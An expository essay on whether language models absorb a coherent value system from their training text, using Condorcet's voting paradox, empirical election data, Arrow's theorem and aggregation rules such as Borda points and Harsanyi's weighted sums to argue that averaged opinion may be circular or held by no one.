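# Why the average of written opinion is no coherent person's value system

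## The claim about averaged opinion and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. The models learn to predict from billions of documents and conversations, written by people who disagreed about many things, including what to eat, whom to tax and when killing is justified. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, have long asked how to put human values into a machine. Some of them now think nobody has to do this for language models, because the models pick up those values from the text they learn from.

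One objection is that millions of people wrote the text, and the average of what they wrote need not be a value system that any consistent person could hold.

### The hope that values come with the text

This hope is usually called "alignment by default". In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) states with little hedging that "LLMs will by default give ethical answers to prompts". An LLM is a large language model, and a prompt is the text a user types in. He argues that people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so public documents contain far more condemnations of murder and theft than plans for them. A model that has learned to continue such documents therefore gives unethical continuations a low probability and hardly ever produces them. Heylighen's example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is", which a model will complete with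 "evil" and practically never with "OK".

The example suits his argument because nearly everyone who writes about killing innocent people agrees about it. Earlier in the same paper, he asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion are harmful, and says people are likely to understand harm differently. Writers don't agree on one completion about abortion, and appealing to what readers find acceptable doesn't single one out.

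Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, draws a similar conclusion from how current models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) wrote that "it turns out models learn what's good and bad from pre-training", the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He said he was only fairly convinced, and he later retracted a footnote that defended insider trading, calling the footnote "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also thinks that models pick up a "vast range of humanlike motivations" at this stage, as quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, but a range of motivations does not amount to a value system.

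Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay, makes the case at more length. Its central claim is that "values are absorbed from the human textual record" and that later training selects among tendencies the model already has. The essay gives the example of a Reddit post declaring that taxes are dumb. One such post contains no moral philosophy, but from millions of them a model learns that "taxes" tends to go with disapproval. The essay also grants that models inherit "all of us", not only the best of humanity. That includes people who want lower taxes, people who want better hospitals, and many who want both.

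An older and more modest version of the claim appears in *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020). Wentworth thought that a model trained for prediction might form a simple internal representation of human values, much as image-recognition networks form one of trees, and that later training could then use that representation. He did not expect prediction alone to make a model good. He put the chance of the simple representation at about 70%, the chance that later training would succeed given the representation at 10–20%, and the chance of the whole path at about 10%. Disagreement among writers poses a different problem for this version, because the model may represent everybody's values very well and the developer would still have to specify whose values to use as the target for training.

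### Who has objected, and to what

A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished what an ideal philosopher might eventually mean by "human values" from what people mean now, which the commenter called "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". Wentworth remarked in the same discussion that values vary across cultures much more than the category of trees does. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which tested the language model GPT-3 on texts with strong culture-specific commitments, likewise denies that there is a single moral canon with which a global system should align.

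*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) comes closest to the wording of the claim about averages. It criticizes Delphi, a model that imitated people's moral verdicts on everyday situations, and finds "inherent contradictions" in modelling ethics by averaging individual judgements. Delphi, however, learned those verdicts from a collection its developers had assembled for the purpose rather than from human writing in general. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) instead criticizes the training of assistants on people's ratings. Such training assumes that a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so it treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen's dissertation on aligning AI with people who differ adds that values vary within one person as well as between people.

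These objections count against the training text itself only if a language model averages its authors' opinions. Whether it does depends on how it arrives at an answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model's context is the text it uses to produce the next word. From the context, the model computes a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program then randomly picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can get different answers.

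A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "mountains" a 60% probability and "coast" 40% after "For our holiday we should go to the". At temperature 1, it will write "mountains" in about 60 runs out of 100. As the temperature falls towards 0, that share rises until the model writes "mountains" almost every time.

The context includes everything earlier in the conversation, including the model's own words. A model could have learned to be an average author, which answers each question from the pooled shares of all authors, regardless of its earlier answers. It could instead have learned to be a mixture of authors, which represents different writers separately and uses the context to infer which of them is writing. The objection from averaging is much stronger against an average author.

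A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, in which people often rate its answers and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people liked. If post-training completely determined the assistant's values, the values in the original text would hardly matter, and much alignment research has roughly assumed this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual view of the base model as a "relatively neutral substrate" that post-training then shapes.

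Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, have evidence against that assumption. They examined ten reward models, programs that score an assistant's answers during post-training in place of a human rater. Those built on Llama, Meta's family of models, leaned towards words of "agency" (roughly, competence and getting ahead), and those built on Google's Gemma towards words of "communion" (warmth and getting along). The difference persisted when the human ratings and the training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it back to the underlying models. So the earlier stage leaves a mark, which is half of what the optimists need. But the two families came out of that stage with different leanings, which sits awkwardly with the idea that one set of human values is waiting in the text for any model to find. (Llama and Gemma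 differ in more than their text, so the comparison can't settle that point.)

### Preferences, rankings and the money pump

Nora is planning a week off and can go to the mountains, to a city or to the coast. She would rather go to the mountains than to a city. This comparison between two options is a preference. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Here, preferences are coherent if they have both properties. Coherent preferences yield a ranking, an ordering of all the options from best to worst.

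A utility function gives each option in such a ranking a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If Nora likes the mountains best and the coast least, mountains, city and coast could get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Her preferences must meet further conditions if the numbers are also to measure how strongly she prefers one holiday to another, or to predict her choices among gambles.

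Now suppose that Nora's preferences run in a circle: mountains over city, city over coast, coast over mountains. No utility function can represent them, because the numbers would have to satisfy

u(mountains) > u(city) > u(coast) > u(mountains),

and no number is greater than itself. Her practical trouble is worse. Say she holds a voucher for the coast. A travel agent offers her the city voucher in exchange for hers and €10, and she accepts, since she prefers the city and thinks the difference worth €10. For another €10 she trades the city for the mountains, and for a third €10 the mountains for the coast. She now has the voucher she started with and €30 less, and nothing in her preferences stops her from going round again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

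A sensible Nora would see the trick coming and refuse to trade, which would save her money but leave her preferences circular. If she could take any one of the three vouchers for free, she would still prefer another to whichever she took. Circular preferences therefore fail as a guide to action even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

Gaps are less serious. Suppose that Nora can't compare the coast with the mountains, not even as equals. She can take either without regret, but a series of swaps could still leave her worse off. She might swap the mountains for the coast, and then the coast for a mountain holiday in a worse hotel, which she also can't compare with the coast. That holiday is plainly worse than the one she started with. She can avoid this if she remembers what she gave up and declines the last swap, so many philosophers think completeness is a less pressing demand than transitivity.

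### What counts as a value system

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define "values" and use preferences as a stand-in. The definitions that do appear also tend to rely on preferences. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgements in different contexts.

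Here a value system means at least a set of coherent preferences, and usually also judgements and beliefs that fit together. Someone might think that taxes should fall, that public spending should rise and that the state should not borrow more. Each opinion is reasonable on its own, but the three can't all be satisfied unless the money comes from somewhere else. Checking any two of them wouldn't reveal the conflict, and neither would asking the person to rank unrelated options, such as holidays.

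Smart and colleagues would object even to this, because they think preferences reduce complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices. They point to the pluralist tradition in philosophy, which holds that love, knowledge and justice are each good in themselves and that no single scale measures them all. A pluralist may well have gaps in her ranking and be no less reasonable. So a gap in a model's preferences is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Circular or flatly contradictory preferences are better evidence.

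Real people are a harder problem for the claim, because they may not be coherent either. Heylighen argues that evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms of selection and never merged them into one utility function. Wentworth also doubts that human values form a utility function, though he says his proposal does not need them to. If they are right, the coherent individual is an idealisation. The claim can still be true, since it concerns what a consistent person could value, whether or not such a person exists. But it becomes a weaker criticism of models, because a model with circular preferences may be no less coherent than many of the people it learned from.

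### Two readings of "no coherent individual"

On one reading, the claim is that the average contradicts itself. Three friends can each rank three holidays consistently, yet when they vote on the options two at a time, majorities can prefer mountains to city, city to coast, and coast to mountains. These majority preferences form a circle, so they don't give the group a consistent ranking.

An average of opinions can be consistent even if nobody holds it. Suppose half the people in a town want a speed limit of 30 km/h and half want 50. The average is 40, which is a consistent position that nobody in the town asked for.

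These two charges are easy to confuse, but they can't both apply to the same set of opinions, since it can't be both consistent and inconsistent. A contradiction is a defect no matter who holds the view, whereas a view that nobody holds is not obviously defective. A speed limit of 40 km/h may be a decent compromise between 30 and 50, and councils often settle on such numbers. Someone who objects to it has to give a further reason. Perhaps those who want 30 are thinking of the children outside a school, those who want 50 are thinking of an ambulance route, and 40 meets neither need.

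The two claims also need different evidence. A researcher can show that a model contradicts itself using only the model's own answers. Showing that no real person holds its views requires comparing them with the views of actual people. The comparison has to cover each person's full set of opinions, since an unusual combination can be made up of answers that are each quite common. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compares language models' answers to some 150,000 queries with data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and finds that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. A model with such a narrow range of values could still hold exactly the views of some real person, or it could contradict itself.

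## How majority preferences become circular

The three friends choosing a holiday are a small case of a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It arises, for example, when three equal groups of people rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the people then prefer A to B (the first and third groups), two thirds prefer B to C (the first and second), and two thirds prefer C to A (the second and third). These preferences form a majority cycle, although every person has a complete and transitive ranking.

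The options could also be moral priorities. Suppose people write about whether a government should give priority to relieving poverty, protecting personal freedom or protecting nature, and that their rankings follow Condorcet's pattern.

| Ranking (one third of writers each) | Poverty before freedom? | Freedom before nature? | Nature before poverty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, freedom, nature | yes | yes | no |
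| Freedom, nature, poverty | no | yes | yes |
| Nature, poverty, freedom | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every writer has a consistent ranking and so answers no to at least one of these questions, yet the majority answers yes to all three. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest, and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, attributed this to the fact that each majority is a different group of people and nobody belongs to all three. A language model that worked as an average author and always gave the most likely answer would have the same circular preferences, even though no writer it learned from had them.

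The table also shows a limit on how large the majorities in a circle can be. Each person can answer yes at most twice, so the three yes shares add up to at most 200%, and they can't all exceed two thirds. If more than two thirds of people agree on every comparison, there is no circle. That covers cases like Heylighen's, where nearly everyone condemns killing innocent people. But wide agreement on only some comparisons doesn't rule out a circle. If ten equal groups rank ten options in the same looped order, each starting one place further along, every step of the loop has a 90% majority.

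### From Condorcet's voters to one person's criteria

In an example from Condorcet's *Essai*, slightly altered by Guilbaud, 60 voters rank three candidates. Of these, 23 rank them A, B, C; 17 rank them B, C, A; 2 rank them B, A, C; 10 rank them C, A, B; and 8 rank them C, B, A. Majorities therefore prefer A to B (33 to 27), B to C (42 to 18), and C to A (35 to 25). These preferences form a circle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

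According to Guilbaud, Condorcet still looked for a collective opinion in such an electorate, namely the consistent ranking with the most votes behind it. Here that is B, C, A, which 104 of the 180 votes on the three comparisons support. But only 17 of the 60 voters hold that ranking, and it puts B above A, although 33 prefer A to B. Condorcet also thought that these "contradictory systems", in the translation published by the MAA (the Mathematical Association of America), could not arise "without indicating uncertainty" in the voters' opinions. That makes sense for a jury, whose members are all trying to establish the same fact, but in the example of the three priorities nobody needs to be uncertain.

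*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that voters with consistent preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities, not only circles. Two voters are enough to add any one comparison. For example, they can put A above B if one ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in some order, while the other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. They agree that A is better than B and cancel each other out on every other comparison. Contradictory majority preferences are therefore no evidence that any individual voter's preferences are inconsistent.

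In 1843 the economist and philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot made a related objection to the "average man", which the statistician Adolphe Quetelet had put together from average height, average weight, average strength and other averages. Averages taken separately might not fit together, Cournot argued, and then no such man could exist. Guilbaud illustrates this with four right-angled triangles, whose sides measure 5, 12 and 13; 15, 8 and 17; 3, 4 and 5; and 7, 24 and 25. The average sides are 7.5, 12 and 15. The squares of the two shorter sides add up to 200.25, but the square of the longest is 225, so the average triangle isn't right-angled. As with majority voting, the trouble is that each original satisfies a condition that links its parts, and averaging the parts one at a time ignores that link.

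Condorcet's pattern can also arise inside one person. Nora's circular holiday preferences, which looked like a plain mistake, could result from judging holidays by cost, culture and weather, and preferring whichever of two options wins on more of these criteria. Suppose the mountains are cheapest, then the city, then the coast. The city has the most culture, then the coast, then the mountains. The coast has the best weather, then the mountains, then the city. The mountains then beat the city on cost and weather, the city beats the coast on cost and culture, and the coast beats the mountains on culture and weather. Her preferences are circular, so she would again keep paying the travel agent €10 at a time.

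The mathematician Kenneth May took this problem to economics in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He drew on experimental evidence and theoretical arguments to suggest that utility theory can't describe people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. Utility theory requires transitive preferences, and a person who combines several criteria may not have them. Nora could avoid the circle by deciding how much extra culture is worth how much extra money, but it is quite ordinary never to have settled that question. A single conscientious author can therefore contradict herself in the same way a crowd can.

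### The odds when rankings are random

The simplest way to estimate how often circles occur is to assume that each person is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options. Three people can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least two people must hold each of these three preferences, for a total of at least six. Nobody can consistently hold all three, so each person can hold at most two, and three people can hold at most six in total. Each person must therefore lack exactly one of the preferences, and each must lack a different one. The person who doesn't prefer C to A has the ranking A, B, C, and the other two have B, C, A and C, A, B.

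Three people can divide these three rankings among themselves in six ways. The circle can also run in the opposite direction, which gives six more. So 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, are circular.

The share rises slightly as the group grows. Guilbaud gives 7.0% for five voters, 7.8% for nine and 8.4% for 25, with a limit of 8.77%. To see where the limit comes from, consider A's contests against B and C. Four of the six rankings put A above both or below both, and two put A in between, so the two results have a correlation of (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. In a large group the vote margins approximately follow a normal distribution, and the probability that A wins both contests is

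1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

B and C each have the same chance, and at most one option can beat both of the others, so the probability that some option does is about 3 × 0.304 = 0.912. The probability of a circle is therefore about 0.088.

The number of options matters much more than the number of voters. Kelly (1974) studied both effects in *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives*, under the same assumption of random rankings. In simulations with 25 voters, no option beats all the others in 8.4% of cases with three options, 16.6% with four, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. Even when one option does beat all the others, the options below it may form a circle, which leaves no consistent ranking. Ten options contain 120 different trios, so if 8.8% of trios are circular, ten or eleven of them will be circular on average.

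### What elections and surveys show

People don't form their opinions at random, and the record of real elections looks very different from random rankings, though this took a while to establish. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed the studies published until then and called the question "still unsettled". Those studies covered 265 elections and reported 25 cycles, or 9.4%, which is close to the rate for random rankings. But researchers are more likely to write up an election with a cycle than one without. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), for instance, reported a cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, and presented it as a rarity.

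Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, avoided this bias by using a whole series of surveys, from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and they turned these ratings into rankings. A cycle left one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and none of the 212 parliamentary elections without an overall winner. When they also counted cycles below first place, they found them in five of more than 8,000 trios of parties or candidates, or 0.06%.

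Results from actual ballots are similar. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined ranked ballots from 538 elections in the United States, 1,070 in Scotland and 328 in Australia. Two of the American elections, 14 of the Scottish and none of the Australian had no candidate who beat all the others head to head, which is 0.8% overall. One of the American cases was a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Eight of the roughly 10,000 voters could have broken the circle by switching to rank Arab above Worlobah.

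Small groups are more likely to have no overall winner. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 online polls, most of them small, and 26% had no overall winner. Some of those will be ties, which are common when few people vote. In a separate count of polls on the same service, cycles appeared in 17% of those with at least ten votes and 2.1% of those with at least 100.

How often a vote produces an outright winner also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86% of the elections it collected, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city tied with at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to at least one other.

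*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that, with random rankings, when three options are almost tied, majority preferences are as likely to form a cycle as they can be. Each comparison is then much like a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes of three tosses are cycles. Many moral questions divide people almost evenly, so an average of moral opinion could easily be circular.

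But a close contest alone doesn't produce a circle. In a 2017 survey of 938 Dutch voters, Barbaro and Kurella found that the conservative VVD led the GreenLeft party by only eight votes and trailed the liberal party D66 by 15. Reversing both results would have created a circle. Yet when they repeatedly drew new samples from the respondents, circles hardly ever appeared. To reverse both results, a sample needed extra people who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% of respondents had that ranking.

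### Why opinions along a line don't circle

D66 stands between the other two parties on the left-right scale, which is why so few Dutch voters put it last. The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why this position matters. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the options on each side of it less the further away they are. With a left, a centre and a right party, a left-wing voter ranks them left, centre, right, and a right-wing voter does the reverse. A centrist may put either of the other two second, so nobody ranks the centre last.

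Suppose 40% of voters are on the left, 35% are on the right, 15% are centrists who lean left and 10% are centrists who lean right. The centre beats the left by 60% to 40% and the right by 65% to 35%, and the left beats the right by 55% to 45%. The majority ranking is therefore centre, left, right, although the centre has the fewest first choices. D66 was in a similar position in 2017, when it beat every other party one-to-one in the survey but won 12% of the vote.

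The result holds for any number of options. If an odd number of voters are lined up by their favourite option, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The middle voter and everyone further right prefer it to any option on its left, and together they are more than half. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. With the winner removed, the remaining options are still in a line, so the same argument gives second place, then third, until the ranking is complete. Condorcet's example can't arise here because each of A, B and C comes last for a third of the people, so whichever option is put in the middle, the third who rank it last break the rule.

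Real voters only follow the rule roughly. In the Dutch survey, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last, which was enough to prevent a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found that, across elections, a party's distance from a respondent on the left-right scale strongly predicted how much the respondent liked it.

### When people disagree about several things at once

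The protection depends on there being only one line. Suppose three people have to divide a charity's budget. One cares only how much goes to hunger, one only about climate and one only about animals. They start with 34% for hunger and 33% for each of the others. Someone proposes nothing for hunger and 50% each for climate and animals, and the climate and animal campaigners vote for it. The next proposal gives 1% to hunger, nothing to climate and 99% to animals. It passes too, because the hunger campaigner prefers 1% to nothing and the animal campaigner prefers 99% to 50%. Then someone suggests going back to the original split, which the hunger and climate campaigners both prefer. The group is back where it started, after a majority approved a budget that gave almost nothing to the causes of two of the three people.

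Opinions on two independent questions can be drawn as points on a map, where everyone prefers proposals closer to their own point. If three people's points form a triangle, any proposal lies off at least one of its sides, and the two people at the ends of that side would both prefer a proposal slightly nearer to it. So there is always another proposal that a majority prefers. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a proposal can generally survive every majority vote only if people's favourite points balance around it in opposite directions. Barbaro and Kurella call this highly unlikely in a large national election. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that, without such balance, a circle of majority preferences through three proposals can extend across the whole set of options. Whoever decides the order of the votes may then be able to lead the majority to almost any proposal.

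Some political scientists see an advantage in circular majority preferences, because a group that loses now can hope to join a winning majority later. That may be good for a parliament, but it is less obviously good for an assistant that people ask for moral advice, because its answers would depend on the order of the questions.

Whether Plott's and McKelvey's results matter here depends on how many dimensions moral opinion has. Opinion on a single question can look one-dimensional. Answers about how high taxes should be, or how late in pregnancy the law should allow abortion, lie along a scale. Priorities among different kinds of goods are harder to arrange this way. If reducing poverty, protecting freedom and preserving nature lay along a line, hardly anyone would rank the middle one last. But some people would rank nature last because jobs and liberties seem more urgent, others would rank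 freedom last because they would accept strict rules to save forests or feed the poor, and others would rank poverty last because they think it is not mainly the government's business. None of the three is a natural middle, and pluralists about value would not expect one.

Party preferences are firmer evidence, though they cover only part of morality. Barbaro and Kurella found that accounting for people's ratings took three underlying dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. If even ratings of parties, which voters routinely place from left to right, have two or three dimensions, moral opinion as a whole probably has at least as many. Yet circles almost never occurred in these same elections. With several dimensions, circles are no longer ruled out, but they remain uncommon as long as opinions cluster enough that some rankings are much rarer than others. The city rankings may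 show what happens when opinions don't cluster this way, since a city can be cheap, safe or sunny without being the other two.

A low rate of circles is also less reassuring for a value system than for an election. An election needs one winner from a handful of candidates, whereas a value system has to order a great many things. A hundred options contain 161,700 trios. Even at the 0.06% that Barbaro and Kurella found for parties and candidates, about a hundred of those trios would be circular, and a single one is enough to rule out a complete ranking. (The rate for moral options could be higher or lower than the rate for parties.)

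The result also depends on how much each person counts. The Peruvian cycle of 2011 disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. In Croatia's 2007 election, weighting had the opposite effect, and cycles appeared in 11.4% of the samples they redrew. People also carry unequal weight in written text, because some post every day and others never write anything.

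## Arrow's theorem and what each averaging rule gives up

Kenneth Arrow asked whether another way of combining opinions could avoid the cycles that majority voting can produce. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) listed conditions that any reasonable method should meet and proved that no method meets them all.

### Arrow's five conditions

An aggregation rule, in Arrow's sense, takes a ranking from each person and returns a collective preference. Below, x ≻ᵢ y means that person i prefers x to y, x ≻ y means that the collective does, and x ≽ y means that the collective finds x at least as good as y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what has become their standard form:

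- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings R₁, …, Rₙ.
- *Social ordering.* The result is complete and transitive. For all x, y and z, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective: if x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective choice between x and y depends only on how people compare x and y. If each person compares x and y the same way in two lists of rankings, the rule must compare them the same way for both lists.
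- *No dictator.* There is no person d such that, for all x and y, x ≻ y whenever x ≻_d y, whatever the others prefer.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority voting meets all five.

### Why decisive groups shrink to one person

The proof is easiest to follow in terms of decisive groups. A group is decisive over A against B if the collective prefers A to B whenever everyone in the group does, whatever anyone else thinks. By unanimity, the group of all people is decisive over every pair of options. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating this step leaves a single decisive person.

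First, a group that prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group once gets A ranked above B although everyone outside it prefers B. By independence, it will do so whenever people divide this way over A and B. Now let the group's members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The collective prefers A to B because the group prevails on that pair, and B to C because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers A to C. The outsiders can rank A and C in any way, so the group is decisive for A over C. Similar steps make it decisive on every other pair. Arrow goes through these steps for a society of two people.

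Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two smaller groups, G and H. Unrestricted domain allows them to have these rankings:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | A, B, C |
| H | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

This is Condorcet's pattern again, but the groups can be of any size. G and H are decisive together and both prefer B to C, so the collective prefers B to C. If it also prefers A to C, G has prevailed against everyone else, since only G prefers A to C, and G is therefore decisive over every pair. If it does not, completeness makes C at least as good as A. Since B is above C, B must then be above A. Only H prefers B to A, so H is decisive over every pair.

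Either way, a smaller group decides everything. Repeating the argument shrinks the group to one person whose preferences always prevail, which the last condition forbids.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that every rule meeting the other four conditions produces an incoherent result for some list of rankings. The rankings people actually hold may not form such a list, so an average of their opinions may still be coherent. Arrow pointed out that the voting paradox "need not occur", and majority voting works for single-peaked preferences. The theorem also doesn't show how often incoherent results occur.

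It is unclear whether independence matters when there is only one list of rankings to combine, because the condition concerns what would happen if people's preferences were different. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we can expect a new collective ranking without requiring it to resemble the old one in any particular way. Someone could say the same about a language model trained once on one body of text. The objection is less convincing if developers keep training new models on newer text, since it would be odd for a new model to rank building a hospital against building a school differently from the old one only because people had changed their minds about motorways.

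With only one list of rankings, a "dictator" need not be sinister. The social choice theorist Aanund Hylland observed that such a person may simply be on the winning side of every question, in which case the average view is that person's own view.

### Five neighbours choose a colour

Five neighbours want to paint their shared front door. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The usual aggregation rules produce different results from these rankings.

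| Rule | Result | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Blue, red, green | Transitivity, for some lists of rankings |
| Unanimity | Red above green, nothing else | Completeness |
| Borda points | Red, blue, green | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Summed utilities | Depends on how strongly people feel | The use of rankings alone: it needs a common scale between people |
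| One person's ranking | Whatever that person prefers | Everyone else's preferences |

Pairwise majority does well here, since three of the neighbours hold the ranking it produces, but it can't guarantee transitivity. The economist James Buchanan asked in 1954 why a group should have to meet a standard of rationality meant for individuals. Arrow later answered that transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the order in which the group considers the options.

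Under the unanimity rule, the collective prefers one colour to another only if all five neighbours do. Everyone prefers red to green, but the rule leaves blue unranked against both. All five could accept the result because it contradicts none of them, but the rule usually ranks few pairs. Arrow gives the example of abolishing a tax on one commodity. Doing so and compensating the losers could make everyone better off, but many ways of compensating them would do that, and unanimity doesn't select one. Among millions of writers, hardly any comparison is unanimous.

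The neighbours could fill the gaps by treating undecided pairs as equally good. Then blue ties with red and green ties with blue, yet red is better than green, so the result is still not transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a rule meets Arrow's other conditions but only strict preferences have to be transitive, there is always a group whose members each have a veto. The collective follows the group whenever its members all agree and never overrules any of them.

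Borda points, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, always give a complete and transitive ranking because the points are numbers. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Red wins with 7 points (two 2s and three 1s), ahead of blue with 6 (three 2s) and green with 2 (two 1s), even though three of the five neighbours prefer blue to red. If the shop runs out of green paint, each person gives 1 point to their favourite and 0 to the other, so blue beats red by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about either colour.

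The placement of green decides the winner, even though all five neighbours like it less than red. The two who favour red put green between red and blue, so each gives red a two-point lead over blue. The three who favour blue put it directly above red, so each gives blue only a one-point lead. In effect, Borda points measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the number of options ranked between them. If the two red supporters moved green to the bottom, blue would win by 8 points to 7, again without anyone changing their mind about red and blue. The blue supporters could also win by falsely claiming to rank the colours blue, green, red, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4.

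The Borda ranking (red, blue, green) is a consistent average, but none of the five neighbours holds it. Three of them hold the majority ranking of the same opinions.

Other rules also produce a ranking by giving up independence, and their rankings can differ. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Borda points rank the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. A third method, which breaks the majority cycle by dropping its narrowest victory, ranks them B, C, A. Each option wins under one of these rules, so "the average opinion" of those voters is undefined until someone chooses a rule.

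Summing utilities directly counts strength of preference. Suppose the two red supporters give red 10, green 5 and blue 0, and the other three give blue 10, red 9 and green 0. Red wins by 47 to 30, which seems reasonable, since the blue supporters would hardly mind a red door. But the sum is meaningful only if a 10 means the same thing for everyone. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, because nothing determines how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

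Requiring everyone to use the whole scale from 0 to 10 doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. It also brings back the problem with green. If green were removed, the blue supporters would have to give red a 0 instead of a 9, and blue would win by 30 to 20.

Finally, the neighbours could adopt one person's ranking. That ranking is coherent and somebody holds it, so neither objection to averages applies, but it is hardly an average. They could choose the person by lot, which gives everyone an equal chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which this also leaves nobody with a reason to misreport their preferences. Drawing a new name for each comparison could still produce a circular ranking, because the answers might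 come from different people.

### Harsanyi's case for weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi published the strongest reply to the claim that averages can't be coherent. His 1955 theorem concerns preferences among gambles, such as a coin toss between a week in the mountains and a week on the coast. It assumes that everyone follows expected utility theory. This means that their utility for a gamble is the average of their utilities for its outcomes, weighted by probability, and that they prefer gambles with higher utility. It assumes that the collective's preferences work this way too, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. As Wojtowicz and colleagues note, the collective utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones (a constant added to it would make no difference):

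U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Since the collective is indifferent whenever everyone is, its utility for a gamble can depend only on the individual utilities, u₁ to uₙ. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two gambles, and the collective's must be too. For other odds, each utility is the average weighted by the probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

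Coherent averages therefore exist, and under Harsanyi's assumptions they all have this form. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule them out, because Harsanyi uses more information than rankings contain. If Nora is indifferent between a city holiday and a coin toss between the mountains and the coast, then the city's value to her is halfway between the values of the other two. Her choices between gambles show how strongly she prefers one thing to another, but not how the strength of her preferences compares with anyone else's. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that Arrow's result still holds when strength of preference can be measured for each person but not compared between people.

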